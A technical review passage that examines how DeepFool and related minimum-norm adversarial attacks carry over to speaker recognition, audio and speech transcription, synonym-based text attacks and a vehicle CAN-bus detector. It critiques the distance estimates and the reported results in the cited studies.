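In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that identifies which of 251 speakers is talking. They did not use DeepFool, but their results show that two of its requirements can hold for sound. They changed the waveform directly, and they computed gradients through the differentiable conversion from waveform to spectrogram.

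| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | – |
| Fast gradient sign | 25% | About 30 dB |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 0% | About 30 dB |
| C&W, L∞ | 2% | About 60 dB |
| C&W, L2 | 0% | About 75 dB |

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the recording and the perturbation, and every 20 dB means a factor of ten in amplitude. At 75 dB, the perturbation is about 5,600 times weaker than the speech. The two fixed-budget attacks are at 30 dB because their perturbation size was set in advance, so this figure doesn't measure the distance to the boundary.

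The L2 perturbations are so small that the audio file format can affect them. A fast-gradient perturbation changes every value by 0.002. At a ratio of 30 dB, this implies a typical speech amplitude of about 0.06. The C&W perturbation would then have an amplitude of about 0.00001. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, this is about a third of the gap between neighbouring levels in a 16-bit recording. Rounding to that format would remove much of the perturbation, so a distance measured on unrounded values can understate the robustness of a system that reads 16-bit audio.

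Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a claimed person, should suit DeepFool better than identification does. A typical system accepts the speaker if a similarity score s exceeds a threshold τ, so it has only one margin, s − τ, and the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is |s − τ|/‖∇s‖. Jati and colleagues leave verification to future work.

### Why a short perturbation can be audible

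The L2 norm adds up squared changes regardless of their timing or frequency. In a one-second clip of 16,000 values, a perturbation of L2 length 0.1 changes each value by 0.0008 if it is spread evenly, or 160 values by 0.008 each if it is confined to a hundredth of a second. The L2 length and the signal-to-noise ratio are the same, but the second perturbation is 20 dB stronger while it lasts and may be heard as a click. Loud speech can also mask a noise that would be obvious in a pause.

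The L2 norm is also a poor measure of how much sound a perturbation adds to a log-energy spectrogram. Adding 1 to the natural logarithm of the energy multiplies the energy by about 2.7, which adds very little sound in a nearly silent band but a lot in a loud one. The L2 norm counts both changes equally.

Which of two perturbations is quieter can also depend on how loudness is measured. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) compared two perturbations of spoken commands. The first had a slightly better signal-to-noise ratio, 27.4 dB against 26.7 dB, but its highest peak was only 18.9 dB below the speech, while the second's was 24.6 dB below. The first is therefore quieter by an L2 measure but louder by a measure similar to L∞.

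Jati and colleagues also used PESQ, a standard score for telephone quality that compares a degraded recording with the original and runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The C&W L2 perturbations scored about 4.4. The paper says at one point that C&W's L∞ perturbations are more perceptible than those of the fixed-budget attacks, but it concludes that C&W has the best perceptual quality. The signal-to-noise ratios support that conclusion.

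DeepFool's formula can include a simple model of hearing. Suppose a change rⱼ to value j costs aⱼ times as much as usual, so the size of a perturbation is √Σ(aⱼrⱼ)². Substituting sⱼ = aⱼrⱼ turns this into an ordinary L2 problem with gradient wⱼ/aⱼ, and the linear step becomes

rⱼ = −f · (wⱼ/aⱼ²)/Σ(wᵢ²/aᵢ²)

In the example with w = (3, 4) and f = 20, suppose changes to the second value count twice as much toward the size of the step. The smallest step is then (−4.62, −1.54), with a weighted size of 5.55, compared with 6.84 for the ordinary step of (−2.4, −3.2). For sound, each frequency band could have a weight based on masking in the original clip. This only works if the weights stay fixed during the attack. PESQ, a measure of speech quality, is too complicated for a step formula of this kind.

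### One perturbation for many clips

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation v greedily from many inputs, using DeepFool for the inner step:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next clip xᵢ. If v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, run the attack from xᵢ + v to find a small extra perturbation Δvᵢ that changes the label.
4. Replace v with v + Δvᵢ. If the result exceeds the size limit, move it back to the nearest permitted point.
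5. Repeat until v changes the label of a chosen share of the clips.

Any error in Δvᵢ becomes part of v. If 100 steps each contain an error of length 0.01, the sum of the errors has length 1 when they all point the same way, but only 0.1 when they are mutually perpendicular. Later steps start from a point that includes the earlier errors, so they can correct some of them. A step that is too long may also change the labels of other clips, and the algorithm then skips those clips.

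Because the size of v is limited, overshooting on one clip can make the attack fail on another. Suppose v can have length at most 1, clip A changes label when the first coordinate of v is at least 0.85, and clip B changes label when the second is at least 0.3. Starting from v = (0.9, 0), an exact step for clip B gives (0.9, 0.3), which has length 0.95 and works on both clips. A step twice as long gives (0.9, 0.6), which has length 1.08 and has to be scaled back to (0.83, 0.55). The scaled v no longer works on clip A.

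Some overshoot can be useful, because a minimal step leaves a clip right at the boundary, where the next update can easily push it back across. Vadillo and Santana made each DeepFool step on spoken commands 10% longer, which leaves some margin against this.

Abdoli and colleagues used DDN for the inner step because it can also target a chosen class. They compared the greedy algorithm with a penalty method that minimises one objective over batches of clips, including those whose labels have already changed. The penalty method also requires a margin over the original class, so it overshoots by design. The table gives results on new clips. The first five networks listed classify environmental sounds, and the last recognises spoken commands.

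| Network | Greedy: fooling rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Penalty: fooling rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% | 25.2 dB | 87.6% | 20.4 dB |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% | 22.9 dB | 85.8% | 20.6 dB |
| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% | 25.0 dB | 83.1% | 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 24.0 dB | 91.9% | 30.0 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% | 26.4 dB | 86.5% | 23.6 dB |
| SpchCMD | 83.4% | 28.5 dB | 87.5% | 26.7 dB |

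The penalty method had the higher fooling rate on all six networks, but it also used a stronger perturbation on five of them. The clearest comparison is on SincNet, where the penalty method had the higher fooling rate with half the amplitude.

The greedy perturbation for 1D CNN Rand fooled the network on 91.1% of the training clips but only 41.2% of new ones. The greedy algorithm used DDN for its inner step, and DDN is usually more accurate than DeepFool, so an accurate inner step does not ensure that the summed perturbation works on new clips. Abdoli and colleagues did not run the algorithm with both attacks, so their results do not show how much DeepFool's errors matter.

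The length of a universal perturbation is also a poor measure of a clip's distance to the decision boundary. It is an upper bound on that distance for every clip whose label the perturbation changes, but the bound is usually very loose because the same perturbation has to work for all of them.

### Transcription has no short list of margins

A transcription network outputs a probability for each character in every short stretch of sound, called a frame. With 29 symbols and 150 frames, there are 29¹⁵⁰, or about 10²¹⁹, possible sequences. Many collapse into the same text, but there are still far too many different texts to compute a margin function for each.

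Changing the symbol in one frame may alter a single letter or nothing at all, so it is not enough to treat every frame as a separate classifier, even though the resulting 150 × 28 = 4,200 margins would be manageable. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) counts an attack as successful only if the number of character edits exceeds half the length of the original transcription. Changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" takes one edit in 13 characters, or 8%, so it does not count. A successful perturbation has to cross the boundaries of many frames at once, whereas DeepFool looks for the nearest single boundary. The edit count also changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

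Neekhara and colleagues therefore kept the greedy algorithm but replaced DeepFool in the inner step. They minimise

c‖r‖² − CTC loss

where the CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification) is high when the network gives the original transcription a low probability. It adds up the probabilities of all the frame sequences that would produce that transcription, so it needs no list of alternatives. The attack takes small gradient-sign steps until enough characters have changed. Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on speech-to-text also used this loss, but to make a chosen sentence more likely.

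This approach does not use DeepFool's distance estimate. The weight c is fixed at 0.5 for all clips, and the inner search stops at its first success, so the perturbation may not be close to minimal. Making the original sentence less likely is also only a proxy for changing half of its characters.

On DeepSpeech, an open-source transcription network, the universal perturbation succeeded on 56.1% of new recordings when its peak was on average 41.9 dB below that of the speech. The success rate rose to 89.1% at 32.3 dB below, then fell to 88.2% at 29.8 dB below. Neekhara and colleagues compare a 32 dB difference to that between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. A larger size limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the final drop must come from the search or from how well its result generalises.

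DeepFool's formula could still apply to one chosen alternative sentence, since the difference between its log-probability and that of the original output is a single margin with a gradient. But reaching a tie between the two would not guarantee that the output changes to the alternative, because a third sentence could be more likely than both.

### From a continuous step to a real word

Text has few classes in tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but words cannot change by small amounts. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, divide the network into an encoder, which turns the text into a vector v, and a final part that classifies this vector. They apply DeepFool only to the final part:

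1. Find the word whose removal most reduces the probability of the correct class.
2. Run DeepFool from v to a boundary point b, and let r = b − v.
3. Replace the word with each of its synonyms in turn, and run the encoder to get the new vector for each.
4. Measure how far each new vector has moved in the direction of r, and keep the synonym that moves furthest. If every synonym moves backwards, keep the original word.
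5. If the label has not changed, repeat with the next word.

The encoder's non-linearity causes no error in this procedure, because line 3 runs the encoder on every candidate instead of linearising it. In the experiments, the final part is a fully connected layer with softmax. If it is a single layer, the logit margins are exactly linear in v, so the boundaries are flat and DeepFool's distance is exact.

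The published examples support this. For a flat boundary between two classes, the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), is proportional to the distance. In one film review, the first replacement reduces the distance from 0.80 to 0.56 and the probability from 84.2% to 76.6%. The log-odds fall from 1.67 to 1.18 and are 2.1 times the distance in both cases. Other reviews give nearly the same factor. One entry, with a distance of −1.89 and a probability of 40.2%, doesn't fit. A factor of 2.1 would give a distance of −0.19, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

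The remaining error comes from replacing the step with a real word. In the table, a negative distance means the text has crossed the boundary.

| Replacement | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| boredom → ennui | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| great → smashing | 1.56 | 0.01 |
| definitely → unquestionably (same review) | 0.01 | −0.79 |
| slammer → jailhouse | 2.64 | −0.98 |
| killer → slayer | 1.59 | −1.60 |

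Replacing "killer" moved the text twice as far towards the boundary as necessary. Replacing "great" left it 0.01 short, and replacing the next word overshot by 0.79. A line search cannot remove these errors because there is no text halfway between two synonyms. The projection onto r also leaves out any movement of v perpendicular to r, so the full change to v can be much larger than these figures.

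The number of replaced words is a more natural measure of perturbation size for text, but DeepFool does not minimise it. The attack chooses each word before measuring how far its synonyms would move the vector, and it never reverses a replacement. Suppose the boundary is 0.9 away, the most important word has a synonym that moves the vector by 0.3, and the next word has one that moves it by 1.0. The attack would replace both words, although replacing the second alone would be enough.

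Meng and Wattenhofer compared their attack with PWWS, an earlier method that uses word importance and class probabilities. Each cell shows the success rate, then the share of words replaced.

| Dataset and encoder | Geometry-inspired attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional | 96.1%, 3.2% | 89.0%, 3.6% |
| Film reviews, recurrent | 99.1%, 3.0% | 84.1%, 3.8% |
| News articles, convolutional | 86.5%, 16.3% | 86.0%, 10.0% |
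| News articles, recurrent | 87.1%, 14.9% | 79.9%, 15.3% |

The geometric direction is clearly useful for film reviews. On news articles with the convolutional encoder, PWWS had almost the same success rate with far fewer replacements, so the geometry-inspired attack was well above the minimum there. (PWWS ran on 1,000 random texts and the new attack on the whole test set, which is unlikely to explain so large a difference.)

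A replacement can also change the text's meaning. People assigned the correct label to 90% of the original news articles but only 81% of the altered ones. For film reviews, the figures were 92% and 90%. If a reader would also change the label, a change in the network's label is not evidence of poor robustness.

### Clipped gradients in a vehicle network

Control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to recognise false data among 20 signals and used DeepFool to test its robustness. DeepFool has only one margin to linearise here because there are two classes, normal and attack.

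One modified version of DeepFool limits every component of the gradient to between −0.95 and 0.95 and multiplies each step by 0.5. Together, these changes reduced the perturbation's average L2 length by 28%, from 53.7 to 38.7, while the success rate stayed at 99%. The two changes were not tested separately.

A recurrent layer applies the same operation many times, so its gradient is a long product that can explode or shrink almost to zero. Dang and colleagues expected exploding gradients to make the perturbation large, so they clipped the gradient. But DeepFool's step has length |f|/‖w‖, so a huge gradient shortens the step, and clipping lengthens it by reducing ‖w‖.

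For example, suppose the margin is linear with gradient (3, 0.4) and has to rise by 1. The exact step has length 0.33. Clipping changes the gradient to (0.95, 0.4), which gives a step of length 0.97 that raises the margin by 2.8. Multiplying this step by 0.5 still raises the margin by 1.4. The improvement therefore probably comes from the factor of 0.5, which is the damping of Mikołajczyk and colleagues with γ = 2.

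Vanishing gradients are the main danger for DeepFool because they make its steps too long. If the margin has to change by 1 and the gradient has length 0.01, the step has length 100. Clipping the gradient doesn't help, because its components are already small. Limiting the length of each step would address this directly.

The printed algorithm raises further doubts because it uses the model's output as a loss without subtracting the value at which the two classes tie. It also adds another step before checking whether the previous point changed the label, so it returns a perturbation it has not tested.

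After adversarial training, Dang and colleagues report accuracies of up to 98.95% under DeepFool and 99.47% under their variant. The test set has about 190 instances, so the difference is one instance. DeepFool does not limit the size of its perturbations, so a working attack should eventually change the label of almost any input. High accuracy under DeepFool therefore means that the search failed or that the perturbations came from a different network. The paper does not report the average perturbation length on the retrained network, which would have been more informative than accuracy.

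The L2 distance is also hard to interpret here. The 20 signals include steering angle, engine speed, temperature and voltage, so the distance depends on how each is scaled. DeepFool treats all the signals as independent continuous numbers, but the brake signal has only a few possible values, and a checksum has to match the rest of its message. DeepFool's end point may therefore not correspond to any valid set of messages.

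### Which corrections should transfer

The audio studies are direct evidence that gradient-based minimum-norm attacks can work outside images. Jati and colleagues ran C&W on waveforms, and Abdoli and colleagues used DDN on clips of about 51,000 values. The evidence shows that DeepFool can change labels, but not that its distances are accurate. None of the studies in this section ran SuperDeepFool, FAB or Improved DeepFool, so the case for those corrections here rests on their mathematics.

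A line search should work for waveforms and spectrograms, because their perturbations can be scaled by any factor. On the emotion networks, it could remove much of the perturbation's excess length. If DeepFool's direction were right but its perturbation were 7.6 times too long, a line search would shorten the perturbation by 87%.

SuperDeepFool's projection should also work on waveforms under the L2 norm, but it would be less reliable after a large overshoot, because the gradient at DeepFool's end point may then differ greatly from the boundary's normal. A line search before the projection, as well as after it, would avoid this. The projection would not help in Meng and Wattenhofer's final layer if the boundary there is already flat.

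Abdoli and colleagues found that adding a universal perturbation pushed almost all audio clips outside the permitted range, and they suggest clipping the result to that range. For a perturbation of a single audio clip, FAB would instead include the range in every linear step.

For signals with fixed levels, an evaluator can round the perturbed input to valid values and check the label again. If the label still differs from the original, the size of the rounded perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest valid input with a different label. If rounding restores the original label, the unrounded perturbation gives no such bound.
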